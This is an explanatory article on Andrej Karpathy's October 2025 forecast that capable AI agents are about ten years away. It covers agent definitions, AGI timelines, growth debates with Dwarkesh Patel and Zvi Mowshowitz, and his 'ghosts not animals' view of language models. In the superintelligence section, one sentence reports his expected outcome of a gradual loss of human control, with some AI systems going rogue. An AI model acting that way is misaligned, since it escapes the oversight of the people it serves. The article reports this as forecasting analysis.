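# Andrej Karpathy's October 2025 forecast that capable AI agents are a decade away

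## What was expected of AI agents before October 2025

Andrej Karpathy is an artificial intelligence (AI) researcher and teacher who helped found OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and later ran AI at the carmaker Tesla. On 17 October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the episode *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that AI agents able to do an employee's work were about ten years off. An agent usually means an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser or a code editor. Executives at the leading AI companies had spent much of that year promising agents straight away, and Karpathy gave his ten-year estimate in response.

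According to his website, Karpathy first encountered deep learning, the training of large neural networks, in Geoffrey Hinton's class at the University of Toronto. He went on to a doctorate at Stanford, where he designed the university's first deep learning course. He was a founding member and research scientist at OpenAI from 2015 to 2017, then spent five years as director of AI at Tesla, where he led the computer vision work for its Autopilot driving system. He worked at OpenAI again in 2023 and 2024. Hindustan Times' *Who is Andrej Karpathy?* dates his second departure to February 2024, after which he founded Eureka Labs, a company that aims to combine human teaching with AI assistants, according to Mint. He was known to a wider public for coining "vibe coding" in February 2025 to describe programming by telling a model in plain English what one wants. That October, the newsletter Understanding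 AI described him as something of an elder statesman of the industry.

Karpathy had inside knowledge of the AI laboratories but worked for none of them when he made the forecast. Fortune (2026) reported that he joined OpenAI's rival Anthropic in May 2026.

### From language model to agent

Suppose a bakery's website charges the wrong total whenever a customer orders more than one loaf, and the owner wants a person or an AI agent to fix it.

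A language model begins as a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers take a very large body of text, most of it from the internet, and split it into tokens (words or pieces of words). The network then has to predict each token from the ones before it. For example, if a program contains "total = price ×", the next token is very probably "quantity". The training algorithm calculates a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.1 for a confident correct guess (p = 0.9) and about 4.6 for a bad miss (p = 0.01). The algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. After trillions of such predictions, the network can write plausible code for a shopping basket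 without having been given any rules for doing so. The weights normally stay fixed after training ends.

The bakery's own code was almost certainly absent from that text or a tiny part of it. To work on the code, the model needs it in its context window, the text it takes in while producing an answer. In the interview, Karpathy compared what a model holds in its weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the context window to working memory. Patel gave figures for the contrast. Meta's Llama 3 went through about 15 trillion tokens in pre-training, so the version with 70 billion weights has room for roughly 0.07 bits per token of training text. For each token in the context window, the running model keeps about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results, some 35 million times as much. This ratio compares storage and is a poor guide to understanding, but it fits a familiar experience.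 A model asked about a book from memory gives a roughly right answer, and a much better one when the chapter is pasted in.

Pre-training teaches a model to continue text, including bad text such as the buggy code that is common on the internet. Reinforcement learning then trains it to get results. Developers set the model a task, let it make many attempts, score each one, and adjust the weights to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. For a basket like the bakery's, an automatic test could provide the score by checking that two loaves at four dollars each come to eight dollars. If three attempts in ten pass, training favours whatever those three did. Understanding AI credits this method with the "reasoning" models of late 2024, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and with the agents that followed.

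The model still only produces text. A fairly simple piece of ordinary software around it turns it into an agent. The model writes a request in an agreed format, for instance to open the file that computes the basket. The software opens the file, adds its contents to the context window and runs the model again. The model then writes a correction, and the software saves it. Next, the model requests the two-loaf test, and the software runs it and returns "expected 8, got 4". This cycle repeats until the test passes or somebody stops it. All the information gathered about this bakery is in the context window, so next week's session starts without it unless someone saves notes.

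Karpathy had tried to build this kind of agent at OpenAI, long before the necessary components existed. In a project called Universe, he worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It learned only by reinforcement, without an underlying language model. He told Patel that an agent pressing keys more or less at random almost never earns a reward, so it has almost nothing to learn from, however much computing power it uses. The systems of 2025 could do better because pre-training had already taught them what a web page or a form is. He concluded that people in the field, himself included, had tried to build full agents too early several times. This is only one man's experience, but it helps explain why a slogan about agents would irritate him.

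Practitioners also disagreed about what counted as an agent. At a conference in early 2025, the engineer Shawn Wang (2025), in *Why Agent Engineering*, went through the hundreds of definitions that the programmer Simon Willison had collected from the public. Some people required only that an agent use tools, while others required that it run for a long time or have permission to act on a person's behalf. Much of the disagreement about whether agents arrived in 2025 comes from these differences, since the claim can be true under one definition and false under another.

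### AGI, timelines and time horizons

The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is also weakly defined, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), conceded in his blog post "Three Observations". He used it for a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. Karpathy's definition is stricter because it requires a system that can do any economically valuable task at human level or better. A system could meet Altman's definition years before one meets Karpathy's, so a short forecast from Altman and a long one from Karpathy may conflict less than they seem to.

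In AI, a timeline is an estimate of when AGI or a similar milestone will arrive, and a short timeline is one of a few years. During 2025, a measurement from the research group METR, called the time horizon, had begun to shape these estimates. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. A model with a one-hour horizon therefore succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. This doesn't mean it can be trusted to work unattended for an hour, and a 50% success rate may be of little use for a job such as balancing a bakery's till.

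### The year of agents

OpenAI led in raising expectations for agents. On 5 January 2025, Altman wrote in a post called "Reflections" that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI as it had traditionally understood the term. He added that in 2025 the first agents might "join the workforce" (his quotation marks) and materially change what companies produce. In a Davos interview on 21 January, reported in Axios' *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says* (2025), OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, said there was "no question" that ChatGPT would go from answering questions to doing things in the world, such as filling out forms and getting restaurant reservations.

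On 23 January Altman announced a livestream for OpenAI's first agent launch, and 23 minutes later Greg Brockman, the company's president, posted "2025 is the year of agents." The Current's *OpenAI Releases First Agent* reproduces both posts. Brockman's post is a dated, first-hand use of the slogan, made as part of a product launch, but he probably did not invent it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, names him as one of several people who had said it. Wang adds Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Karpathy told Patel he wasn't sure whose words he had been answering.

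OpenAI's Operator was an agent that typed, clicked and scrolled through websites in its own browser to do tasks such as buying groceries or filing expenses. At first, only US subscribers to a $200-a-month plan could use it, and it handed control back to users to enter passwords and card numbers. Platformer's *OpenAI launches its agent* called it "promising but frustrating" and noted that the big AI labs had been signalling for months that agents would have a breakout year.

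OpenAI promised less in its more careful writing. In "Three Observations", of 9 February, Altman asked readers to imagine a software engineering agent that could do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience does, on tasks of up to a couple of days. It would need a great deal of supervision and be surprisingly bad at some things. He called it a relatively junior virtual coworker, which is close to the intern that Karpathy would use as his test in October. Altman wrote that agents would "eventually" feel like that but gave no year; the date came from the slogan.

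In a March 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic (2025), the maker of the Claude models, wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Its website summarised the submission more firmly, saying that Anthropic expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. The first wording gives the earliest date in a range and the second a central expectation, so any judgement of the forecast's accuracy depends on which is used. Anthropic described a system that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and use every interface available to a person doing digital work. Such a system would surely pass as a good intern, so on the firmer wording Anthropic expected, within two years, a more capable system than the one Karpathy would later place a decade away.

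Karpathy attributed these expectations partly to companies having products to sell and money to raise. That doesn't explain the third forecast, *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In the scenario, which Kokotajlo wrote with Eli Lifland and others, AI reaches human level within a few years and then speeds up its own development. Its opening is modest, though. The chapter for mid-2025 is titled "Stumbling Agents", and the group's forum copy describes companies advertising agents as personal assistants that will order a burrito on request. The group clarified in November 2025 that 2027 had been its single most likely year for AGI when *AI 2027* came out, and that its median estimates were somewhat later. A person could therefore expect AGI very soon and still expect the agents of 2025 to disappoint.

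### What coding agents could do by the autumn

Agents came closest to meeting expectations in programming. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both products of 2025, run the loop described above on a programmer's own files. They search a project, edit it, run the tests and try again. In its review of the year for developers, OpenAI wrote that more teams had stopped prompting step by step and started delegating work to agents, but it was describing its own customers and gave no error rate. Karpathy, who had less reason to flatter the tools, told Patel that he used Claude and Codex daily and found them extremely impressive.

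In his June 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Karpathy described his own experiments with AI coding. He built a basic iPhone app in a day without knowing Swift, the language it was written in. He also made MenuGen, which turns a photograph of a restaurant menu into pictures of the dishes, and had a demonstration running on his laptop within a few hours. Making it a real service took another week, because he had to add logins, payments, a domain name and hosting. Nearly all of that meant clicking through settings pages in a browser, following written instructions that he thought a computer should have been carrying out. In serious work he kept the changes small. An agent could produce a thousand new lines at once, but he then had to spend his time checking them for bugs and security holes.

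Given the bakery's code and a test, an agent of autumn 2025 might well have found the faulty line in minutes. It was less likely to be able to open an account with a new payment company or to know which regular customers get a discount.

Sympathetic observers disagreed about whether this made 2025 the year of agents. Simon Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, a blog note named after the episode, recalled that he had accepted the claim just one day earlier. He attributed their different views to Karpathy's definition of an agent, which was not the one he preferred. Zvi Mowshowitz thought the claim was defensible for coding alone but premature in general, and suggested that 2026 might be the year of agents instead. He also thought ten years was far too long. He believed agents outside programming lacked context and had trouble with the details of operating a computer,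 and he expected engineers to fix much of that quickly once they worked on it.

In "The Gentle Singularity", published on 10 June 2025, Altman wrote that agents capable of real cognitive work had already arrived that year, and he expected systems capable of novel insights in 2026. Karpathy gave his talk a week later at an event for young founders in San Francisco, which *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0* (Wang, 2025) dates to 17 June. He told the audience that talk of a year of agents made him "very concerned", because software is hard in the way that driving is hard, and that this would be the decade of agents. He advised them to build products with a sort of slider that users could move from light assistance to full autonomy as trust allowed. He thought moving it all the way to full autonomy would take roughly the next ten years.

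## The forecast: ten years to capable agents, and no break in economic growth

Four months after that talk, Patel opened his interview by asking why this would be the decade of agents rather than the year. Karpathy expected people to work with agents for a decade and the agents to keep improving over that time. He answered "Actually making it work" when Patel asked what would take so long.

### What would take ten years

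By an agent, Karpathy meant something like an employee or intern you would hire. He asked Patel when he would rather give the work of the people on his podcast to Claude or Codex. Patel wouldn't do so yet, Karpathy said, because the agents "just don't work". He said they lacked intelligence, couldn't handle enough kinds of input besides text, and couldn't operate a computer as an office worker does. They also had no continual learning, so a person couldn't tell them something once and expect them to remember it. He said it would take "about a decade to work through all of those issues", which puts capable agents at around 2035.

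This intern standard depends on what an employer would choose, so no benchmark score can settle whether an agent meets it. An agent might repair the bakery's basket code faster than any student intern and still fail, because the owner would have to explain the regular customers' discount again every Monday. The standard is also imprecise, because Karpathy didn't say what kind of job he had in mind or how much supervision he would allow, and real interns need a good deal of it. Two honest judges could therefore disagree about whether the same agent had passed.

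Willison accepted that agents able to learn continually and replace a person were not coming in 2025. But he wrote that coding agents running tools in a loop "are here already". A company could get a lot of work out of these weaker agents during the ten years Karpathy expects the stronger kind to take.

Some headlines omitted the standard. On 20 October, Fortune (2025) reported in a headline that agents would take a decade "before they even work". Karpathy did say that they didn't work, but he was explaining why Patel couldn't replace his staff with them, and he had just praised Claude and Codex. Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, listed the interview under a narrower title, *It will take a decade to work through the issues with agents* (2025), which is close to his own words.

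### AGI and superintelligence

In the episode's title, AGI is a decade away, but in the conversation Karpathy gave that figure for agents. He seems to have been content with the broader reading, since he later wrote on X that ten years "should otherwise be a very bullish timeline for AGI" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

Karpathy's definition of AGI dates from the early days of OpenAI, and he complained that people had since made up many others. The blogger Daniel Miessler (2025), in *Why I Think Karpathy is Wrong on the AGI Timeline*, thought the definition was good in the abstract but poor for the present debate. Taken literally, "any economically valuable task" includes physical work such as fitting pipes and lifting patients. Karpathy told Patel that people usually exclude physical work, which he called a major concession but accepted. He guessed that 10% to 20% of the economy is pure knowledge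 work that someone could do from home, and that even this comes to a few trillion dollars in the United States. He also expected automation to reach physical work only "some amount of time later" than digital work. The ten-year forecast therefore presumably applies to AGI that excludes physical work, and he gave no date for AGI that includes it.

Karpathy presented his 10–20% figure as a guess. Zvi Mowshowitz based his estimate on Claude Sonnet's answer that about a third of American workers do pure knowledge work and about 15% do pure manual work. If the remaining jobs are half knowledge work and half manual work, knowledge work makes up about 60% of all work. If it is also worth twice as much as other work, it produces about 75% of economic value. A chatbot's answer is weak evidence too, but much of the gap probably comes from what the two men counted. Karpathy meant jobs that are purely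 knowledge work, while the 75% also includes knowledge work within other jobs, such as a nurse's paperwork.

Karpathy would judge how close AGI is by looking at jobs. He would watch call centres first, because the work is digital and repetitive. An employee takes a call, changes some database entries and takes the next call. Even there he expected AI to handle perhaps 80% of the volume and pass the other 20% to people, who would supervise teams of five AIs. He would then wait a year or two to see whether employers hired some of their staff back. He was cautious because of what had happened in radiology. Geoffrey Hinton predicted that the job would disappear, and image recognition did become very good, but the number of radiologists grew because they do much more than read scans, including dealing with patients.

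Doing an intern's work is surely easier than doing every job in the economy, so capable agents should arrive some years before AGI. A single forecast of ten years for both doesn't allow for that gap. Zvi thought ten years was far too long for agents but merely slow for full AGI. He suspected that Karpathy would only count something as an agent if it was essentially AGI.

Karpathy set no date for superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses people. He described it to Patel as the continuation of a long process of automation. Patel objected that automation covers what people already do, while superintelligence implies doing things they can't. Karpathy replied that people also invent things, and that he would count invention as another activity to automate. Zvi thought this made the word "automation" meaningless, since anything an AI ever did would then be "just automation". Karpathy's answer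 sounds more soothing than the outcome he went on to describe as most likely, a gradual loss of human understanding and control, with many competing systems acting for different people and some of them going rogue.

### How he arrived at the figure

Patel said he had no way to predict when something like continual learning would arrive, and asked why Karpathy had said ten years and not one or fifty. Karpathy offered no calculation, but drew on about 15 years of hearing people make predictions about AI and seeing how they turned out. He thought the remaining problems were tractable but difficult, and said, "If I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me."

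Karpathy didn't say what he was averaging, or how likely he thought five years or twenty. He said that very reputable people had kept predicting faster progress than occurred. Zvi agreed that this happens, but thought that AI as a whole had advanced enormously compared with general expectations, certainly since 2018. If Karpathy remembers mainly the missed deadlines, he may have learned to add years to every forecast, including those that were already too cautious.

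The failures Karpathy knew best were early attempts to build agents. AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, had led most AI researchers to work with neural networks, but they trained a separate one for each task. Around 2013, some of them began to build agents that learned to play Atari video games through reinforcement learning. Karpathy says everyone, including OpenAI, spent the next few years training systems on games, which he now calls a misstep. He doubted at the time that this would lead to an agent that could do work like an accountant's. His own Universe project lacked a language model, and he told Patel that agents may still be missing other parts.

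The coding agents of 2025 came twelve years after the Atari work, so a decade isn't an unreasonable time to wait for one missing part. But this is a single case, and Zvi drew a different lesson from it. He agreed about the danger of starting too soon, but added that new capabilities tend to follow quickly once the groundwork exists. The history supports Karpathy's forecast only if agents in 2025 still lacked something as basic as the language model that earlier agents were missing.

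Karpathy seems to have thought that agents needed several smaller advances. Understanding AI cited his remark that he expected a major update to the way language models learn, and that after it "we need three or four or five more". Four to six updates in ten years would mean one about every two years. In his 15 years in AI he had seen only two or three shifts that changed the whole field, so he must have meant lesser ones. He later told Patel that for the most part he expected no giant change of paradigm, which fits this reading, although he had said earlier that such shifts come with almost surprising regularity.

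### The last ten years as a guide to the next

Patel also asked whether AI in ten years would still use something like the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Karpathy answered by applying translation invariance, a term from image recognition, to time. A translation-invariant system recognises a cat wherever it sits in the picture, and Karpathy likewise expected the next ten years to bring roughly as much change as the last ten. In 2015 the transformer didn't exist and the leading networks had a different design, suited to images, but researchers already trained large networks by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights used in pre-training. He expected them to still be doing so in 2035, with a somewhat different design and everything much bigger.

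This forecast about methods is sensible, but it gives less support to the claim that capable agents are ten years away. Neural networks went from labelling photographs and translating sentences in 2015 to writing working software in 2025. Another decade of similar change might well bring agents past the intern standard years before the decade ends.

Karpathy also expected no single source of progress to dominate. He said data, hardware, software and algorithms all have to improve together, and he found their contributions surprisingly equal, which he summarised as "everything plus 20%". As evidence, he told Patel that a few years earlier he had rebuilt a neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues made in 1989 to read handwritten digits in postal codes. He then tried to improve it with what the field had learned in the 33 years since. Better algorithms halved the error, as he remembered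 it. To reduce it further, he had to make the training set ten times larger, and then train for much longer with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it can't just memorise the examples.

He had published the actual figures in 2022 in "Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now", an essay for the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR. The 1989 network had about 9,760 weights and took three days to train on a workstation, using 7,291 small grey images. Karpathy's copy took about 90 seconds to train on a laptop. As far as he knew, the original images had been lost, so he made substitutes by shrinking pictures from a later collection of digits. He tested each version on 2,007 images not used in training. Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023), a set of student notebooks, goes through the same reproduction.

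| Version | Test error | Digits misread |
|---|---|---|
| Original result, 1989 | 5.00% | 102 |
| Karpathy's reproduction, 23 passes through the training data | 4.09% | 82 |
| Modern formula for the penalty | 4.38% | 87 |
| Also a modern rule for adjusting the weights | 3.59% | 72 |
| Also training images shifted by up to a pixel, 60 passes | 2.19% | 43 |
| Also dropout and simpler artificial neurons, 80 passes | 1.59% | 32 |
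| 1989 methods with 50,000 training images, 100 passes | 2.74% | 54 |
| Modern methods with 50,000 training images | 1.25% | 24 |

Karpathy's memory was roughly right, but it slightly understated how much the algorithms contributed. Modern methods removed about 60% of the errors on the original amount of data. Dropout and longer training contributed to that gain before the extra data was added, not after. The larger training set was about seven times the size of the old one, not ten.

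Karpathy's results support the claim that no single change produced all of the improvement, but they don't really support the stronger claim that all the ingredients count equally. Modern methods alone reduced the misread digits from 82 to 32, while more data alone reduced them to 54. Shifting the images by a pixel helped more than any other change of method. With the modern methods in place, seven times as much data corrected only eight more digits out of 2,007, and some of that could be luck. Karpathy also never enlarged the network by much, so the exercise doesn't measure the effect of extra computing power, although he judged that further gains would probably have to come from there.

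At the end of the essay he shifted the comparison into the future, as he would again with Patel. He wrote that a visitor from 2055 would find the networks of 2022 familiar in outline but about ten million times too small. He thought it more important that people were ceasing to train networks from scratch, because they could adapt one large general model to most tasks. If that trend went to the extreme, he wrote, people in 2055 would just ask a gigantic network in English to do something. By October 2025 he was asking Claude and Codex in English every day. He hadn't predicted that this would take until 2055, because he was only describing what a visitor from that year would know. Still, how soon it happened makes it harder to infer slow progress in what AI can do from slow change in how people build it.

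### Mowshowitz's reply

Zvi wondered whether this was the fundamental disagreement about the future, and he objected to both parts of it. He asked readers to imagine a developer who had to keep one ingredient, such as the network's architecture, as it was in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, but could use modern techniques and budgets for all the others. He didn't state the result, but he evidently expected something far better than GPT-3. He thought that improving everything at once is more efficient, but that a company can work around any particular weakness by putting much more into the rest.

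Whether that works depends on how the ingredients combine. If their effects multiply, improving five ingredients by 20% each makes a system about 2.5 times better (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.49), and improving one ingredient 2.5-fold does the same. If the weakest ingredient sets the limit, improving any other achieves nothing. The postal-digit result slightly supports Mowshowitz's view, since extra data helped a great deal even with the methods of 1989. Continual learning is harder to judge, because the missing ingredient may be a method that nobody has found, and more data might not make up for it.

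To Zvi, it seemed "rather crazy" to expect the pace of progress from 2025 to 2035 to resemble that of 2015 to 2025, because investment had become huge and AI was already speeding up AI research. The investment alone doesn't refute Karpathy, since spending on AI also grew enormously in the earlier decade. If each advance costs more than the one before, ever larger budgets may produce only steady progress.

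AI that does AI research would be a difference between the two decades. Karpathy had just written nanochat, a small ChatGPT clone, and found coding agents little help because it was unlike most code on the internet. He agreed with Patel that this weakness with new kinds of code was a reason for his longer timelines. But the evidence came from one programmer using the tools available that autumn, so this part of the forecast was always likely to become outdated fastest.

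### Growth near 2%

Karpathy didn't expect a break in the growth trend even if AI sped up its own development, because he thought computing had been doing that for decades. Compilers freed programmers from writing machine-level instructions, and code editors and search engines saved them more work. He saw autocomplete and agents as a continuation of this progress. An "intelligence explosion" usually means a runaway process in which AI builds ever better AI, but Karpathy thought one was already under way and looked ordinary to the people living through it.

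Karpathy had tried for a while to find AI in figures for GDP, the value of everything an economy produces. He then looked for computers and mobile phones, and told Patel, "You can't find them in GDP." The first iPhone lacked an App Store and many other features people now associate with it, so its effects were spread over many years and disappeared into GDP's smooth curve. He expected the same of AI. The figure of 2% growth came from Patel, who asked whether Karpathy meant that AI would merely keep the economy on that path, as the internet had done. Karpathy said yes, but added a little later that he was willing to be convinced either way.

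Patel expected economic growth to accelerate sharply. He argued that earlier inventions made workers more productive, but true AGI would itself be labour, as if billions of extra people had arrived who could start companies and invent things. Like clever and experienced immigrants, these AIs would work out for themselves how to fit into the economy. He pointed to places such as Hong Kong and Shenzhen, which had grown by more than 10% a year for decades.

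Karpathy answered that computers were labour too. They had taken over a lot of information processing that used to be people's jobs, and self-driving cars were starting to take over driving, but growth hadn't jumped. He thought Patel was assuming "God in a box", a complete and flexible mind that suddenly becomes available for any problem. He expected systems that would succeed at some tasks, fail at others and spread gradually.

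Patel's strongest example was the Industrial Revolution, when by his figures growth rose from about 0.2% a year to 2%. Karpathy was suspicious of the older records and wondered whether Patel was treating the event as magical. Patel replied that it wasn't, and that someone looking closely at 1770 or 1870 would have seen no key invention, yet the economy moved to a growth rate ten times higher. This is a good answer, because Karpathy had argued that smooth technical change implies a constant rate of growth, and the Industrial Revolution was a smooth change in which the rate went up. Hong Kong and Shenzhen are less convincing examples because, as Patel said, they were catching up. They could import machines and methods that richer places had already developed, which an economy at the frontier can't do.

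An economy growing at 2% a year is 1.22 times as large after ten years (1.02¹⁰). At 20%, the rate Patel said he was imagining, it is 6.2 times as large (1.2¹⁰). Growing by 22% takes about a century at 0.2% a year, a decade at 2%, and thirteen months at 20%.

Zvi Mowshowitz accused Karpathy of holding incompatible positions. Within a few minutes, Karpathy had agreed that a million copies of himself working in parallel would bring an intelligence explosion, predicted an exponential that would get "extremely vertical" and be very foreign to live in, and said growth would stay at 2%. The charge is mostly fair. Any steady exponential does get steeper in absolute terms. For example, an economy of 100 units that grows by 2% a year adds 2 units in its first year and about 14 in its hundredth. But over ten or twenty years, most people in rich countries would call 2% growth normal. Mowshowitz added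 that superintelligence would disrupt the trend even if it only designed cheap, safe fusion plants that people could build in a reasonable time.

Karpathy's low guess for knowledge work's share of the economy makes his position more coherent than it first appears. In a very crude model, AI does all knowledge work for free, the economy still needs the same mix of work, and everyone who loses a job moves into the remaining work. If knowledge work was 10% to 20% of the total, output can rise by 11% to 25%. Over ten years, this adds between one and just over two percentage points to annual growth, and then the effect stops. With Mowshowitz's 75%, output can quadruple, which takes growth of about 15% a year over the same period. The model leaves out the inventions that Patel was counting on, but it suggests that some of the disagreement about growth comes from different estimates of how much of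 the economy is knowledge work.

Economic history only partly supports Karpathy's remark about computers. In an article broadly sympathetic to him, Understanding AI cited the economist Robert Solow's 1987 quip that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Three years later another economist, Paul David, offered a possible explanation. Companies first sold electric motors in the 1880s, but factories didn't use them widely until the 1920s, because owners had to redesign buildings in which one steam-driven shaft powered every machine. David thought computers were going through a similar delay. The United States then had a productivity boom from 1997 to 2004, around the time many companies had fully worked computers into their routines. Nobody can say exactly how much of the boom computers caused, but their effect may have appeared in the figures about a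 quarter of a century late. That delay fits Karpathy's picture of slow diffusion, though the boom fits less well with his claim that the effects never show.

With delays like these, growth and productivity figures for 2025 and 2026 can't settle the argument. Growth in a rich country often moves by a percentage point or more from one year to the next because of interest rates, energy prices or government spending, so half a point from AI would be hard to detect. GDP also counts the construction of data centres as it happens, so an AI boom can raise growth before AI has made anyone more productive. Output per hour worked is a better guide, but it is erratic too, and statisticians revise it for years.

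Patel's prediction applies only once AI can replace a person, so growth of about 2% before then is compatible with both views. Several years of 10% growth in an economy at the technological frontier would be strong evidence against Karpathy. If growth were still 2% after AI had done most office work for a decade, that would be strong evidence against Patel.

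## Why Karpathy calls language models ghosts and not animals

Karpathy described what kind of thing he thinks a language model is in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), two weeks before the interview appeared. He was responding to an earlier guest of Patel's, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who wants machines to learn from experience alone, as he thinks animals do. Karpathy agreed that no leading AI system learns like that. People write the text for pre-training, and engineers choose the tasks for reinforcement learning.

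He doubted, though, that anyone would find an algorithm that could start from nothing and learn about the real world by itself. People who think it possible usually cite two examples, AlphaZero and animals. AlphaZero is a program that learned to play Go without seeing any human games, but Karpathy considered Go "essentially a harder version of tic tac toe", far too closed and simple to be good evidence about learning in the real world. He also denied that animals start from nothing.

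Karpathy points out that a newborn zebra can run and follow its mother within a few dozen minutes. When he told the story to Patel, he said a few minutes. The zebra wouldn't get far if it had to start by twitching its muscles at random and waiting for a reward, as Karpathy's own Universe agent had to do with its actions. He concludes that evolution built in most of the zebra's ability. He thinks much of what people call learning in animals is the brain maturing, and the rest adjusts something that already works well.

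Developers can't rerun evolution, so they pre-train networks on internet documents instead. Karpathy calls pre-training "our crappy evolution" because it gives reinforcement learning something to improve. Since the network learns by imitating what people wrote, he thinks the result is less like an animal than a ghost, a bodiless and imperfect copy of humanity's documents.

Animals hardly ever learn through this sort of imitation. In pre-training, the network always gets the exact token it should have produced. A young animal can watch its mother, but nobody moves its muscles for it. The closest example Karpathy could think of was an adult holding a child's hand around a spoon.

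Willison loved the comparison. It is less definite than it sounds, because Karpathy left open how the ghosts would develop. More training might make them more like animals, or they might stay permanently different and still be very useful, as planes are different from birds. He also told Patel that AI would converge on a cognitive architecture similar to ours, which does not fit easily with the second possibility.

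### What DNA can hold

Patel objected that everything evolution passes on has to fit in about three gigabytes of DNA. The true figure is even smaller, since the human genome's roughly three billion letters, at two bits each, take up about 750 megabytes. A language model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, nearly 190 times as much. The brain has something like a hundred trillion connections, far too many for DNA to list the strength of each. Patel argued that evolution must instead have produced a compact recipe for a brain that learns during its lifetime, whereas a language model's weights are the finished brain.

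In the essay, Karpathy had written that an animal's DNA encodes a powerful starting point for the billions of parameters in its brain. He now conceded that the weights themselves aren't stored in DNA. He said that evolution had found some "miraculous compression", and that DNA includes learning algorithms that do part of the work after birth. But he described himself as a practical person who wanted to build useful things, and pre-training was the version of evolution that engineers could carry out.

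That is a good reason to do pre-training, but it doesn't justify the analogy between pre-training and evolution, and Patel pressed him on this. If evolution provides a way of finding knowledge and pre-training provides the knowledge itself, the two seem to serve different purposes. Karpathy said Patel was right to push back.

Zvi thought Patel gave evolution too little credit. He believed it supplies a lot of knowledge, or at least the seeds of it, in remarkably few bits. The zebra example supports him, since a newborn foal that can run has inherited something quite specific, however its DNA does this. Human reasoning may not work the same way. Later in the interview, Karpathy said that many animals are "pre-baked", while humans have to figure things out after they are born. He thought intelligence arises where surroundings change too unpredictably for evolution to fix the right behaviour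 in advance. The zebra, his best example of built-in ability, therefore differs from humans in how much it must learn after birth, which is the difference that matters for office work.

### The cognitive core

Karpathy answered Patel's second objection by separating two effects of pre-training that he called unrelated. The network picks up facts, and it also develops methods of thinking, such as the ability to continue a new pattern in its context window. It develops these methods because the internet text it is trained to predict is full of patterns. Karpathy wanted to keep the methods and remove most of the facts, and he called what would remain the cognitive core. Asked about an obscure treaty, a cognitive core would detect that it lacked the answer and look it up.

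He thinks the facts do harm because models memorise too easily. A model trained once or twice on a string of random characters may recite the whole string, which no person could do after one reading. People remember poorly, so they have to look for general patterns. A model can rely on its huge store of examples instead, and Karpathy suspected that this was why agents did badly on problems unlike anything on the internet.

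Karpathy's own example came from nanochat, which he was training on eight processors that have to combine their results after each step. Most programmers use a standard component for this, but he had written his own short routine. The coding agents kept trying to replace it with the standard component.

Zvi had seen the same behaviour but drew a different conclusion. He thought the agents' expectation was reasonable, because hardly anyone writes such a routine, and that the problem was that they kept to it even when told otherwise. If he is right, the solution is a model that gives more weight to its context, and its knowledge would not have to be reduced. The nanochat story fits both explanations.

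Karpathy was more cautious about separating facts from methods in a July 2024 comment that Willison (2024) copied to his blog. He wrote that demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training data. A worked solution to a chemistry problem, for example, teaches some chemistry as well as a method. He therefore expected models to grow before they could shrink, because large models would have to rewrite the data into a better form, each one preparing it for the next. This process would eventually produce a "perfect training set". Even GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights, would be strong by 2024 standards if it were trained on this set, although it might forget some chemistry.

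Patel asked how big the core would have to be. Karpathy had earlier put it at "a few billion" weights, in a definition quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*. He now guessed that one billion could be enough, and that in 20 years people would have very productive conversations with a model of that size. The leading models at the time had around a trillion, he said. He attributed their size to the pre-training data, in which a random document is much more likely to be stock-ticker symbols or other rubbish than a newspaper article. A network has to be very large to compress so much rubbish.

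Besides cleaner data, he was relying on distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's predictions. Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, explains why this helps. If a training text contains the sentence "one plus one is five", a small model learning from the text alone gets no more credit for guessing the numeral "5" than for guessing "sausage", because only the exact next token counts. A large model would also give "5" a decent probability. By learning from all the large model's probabilities, the small one gets far more information from each sentence.

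Patel was surprised that Karpathy's guess was so high. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with about 20 billion weights, was much better than the original GPT-4, which he said had more than a trillion. Models had shrunk about a hundredfold in two years while improving, so he thought the core might need only tens of millions of weights, or even millions. Karpathy replied that it should take "at least a billion knobs to do something interesting". He added that a model needs some basic knowledge because it can't think properly if it has to look everything up.

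Neither man had much evidence. If models kept shrinking a hundredfold every two years, gpt-oss-20b's successor in 2035 would have two weights. The trend has to stop somewhere, but we can't predict where from how fast models have shrunk so far.

Goedecke is more measured about what small models had achieved. GPT-3 probably had 175 billion weights and scored about 44% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, mathematics and language. A later Google model, 58 times smaller, scored about 65%. This is encouraging for Karpathy, but MMLU tests plenty of facts, so the small model can't have improved simply by trading knowledge for reasoning. Goedecke also notes that small models had overtaken GPT-3.5 but were still mostly toys, because people preferred the much better large ones. Small models are attractive because they are cheaper to run. He estimates that a phone would need about 30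 seconds per token to run a model like Claude Sonnet 4, whereas a small enough model could work in the background all day for almost nothing.

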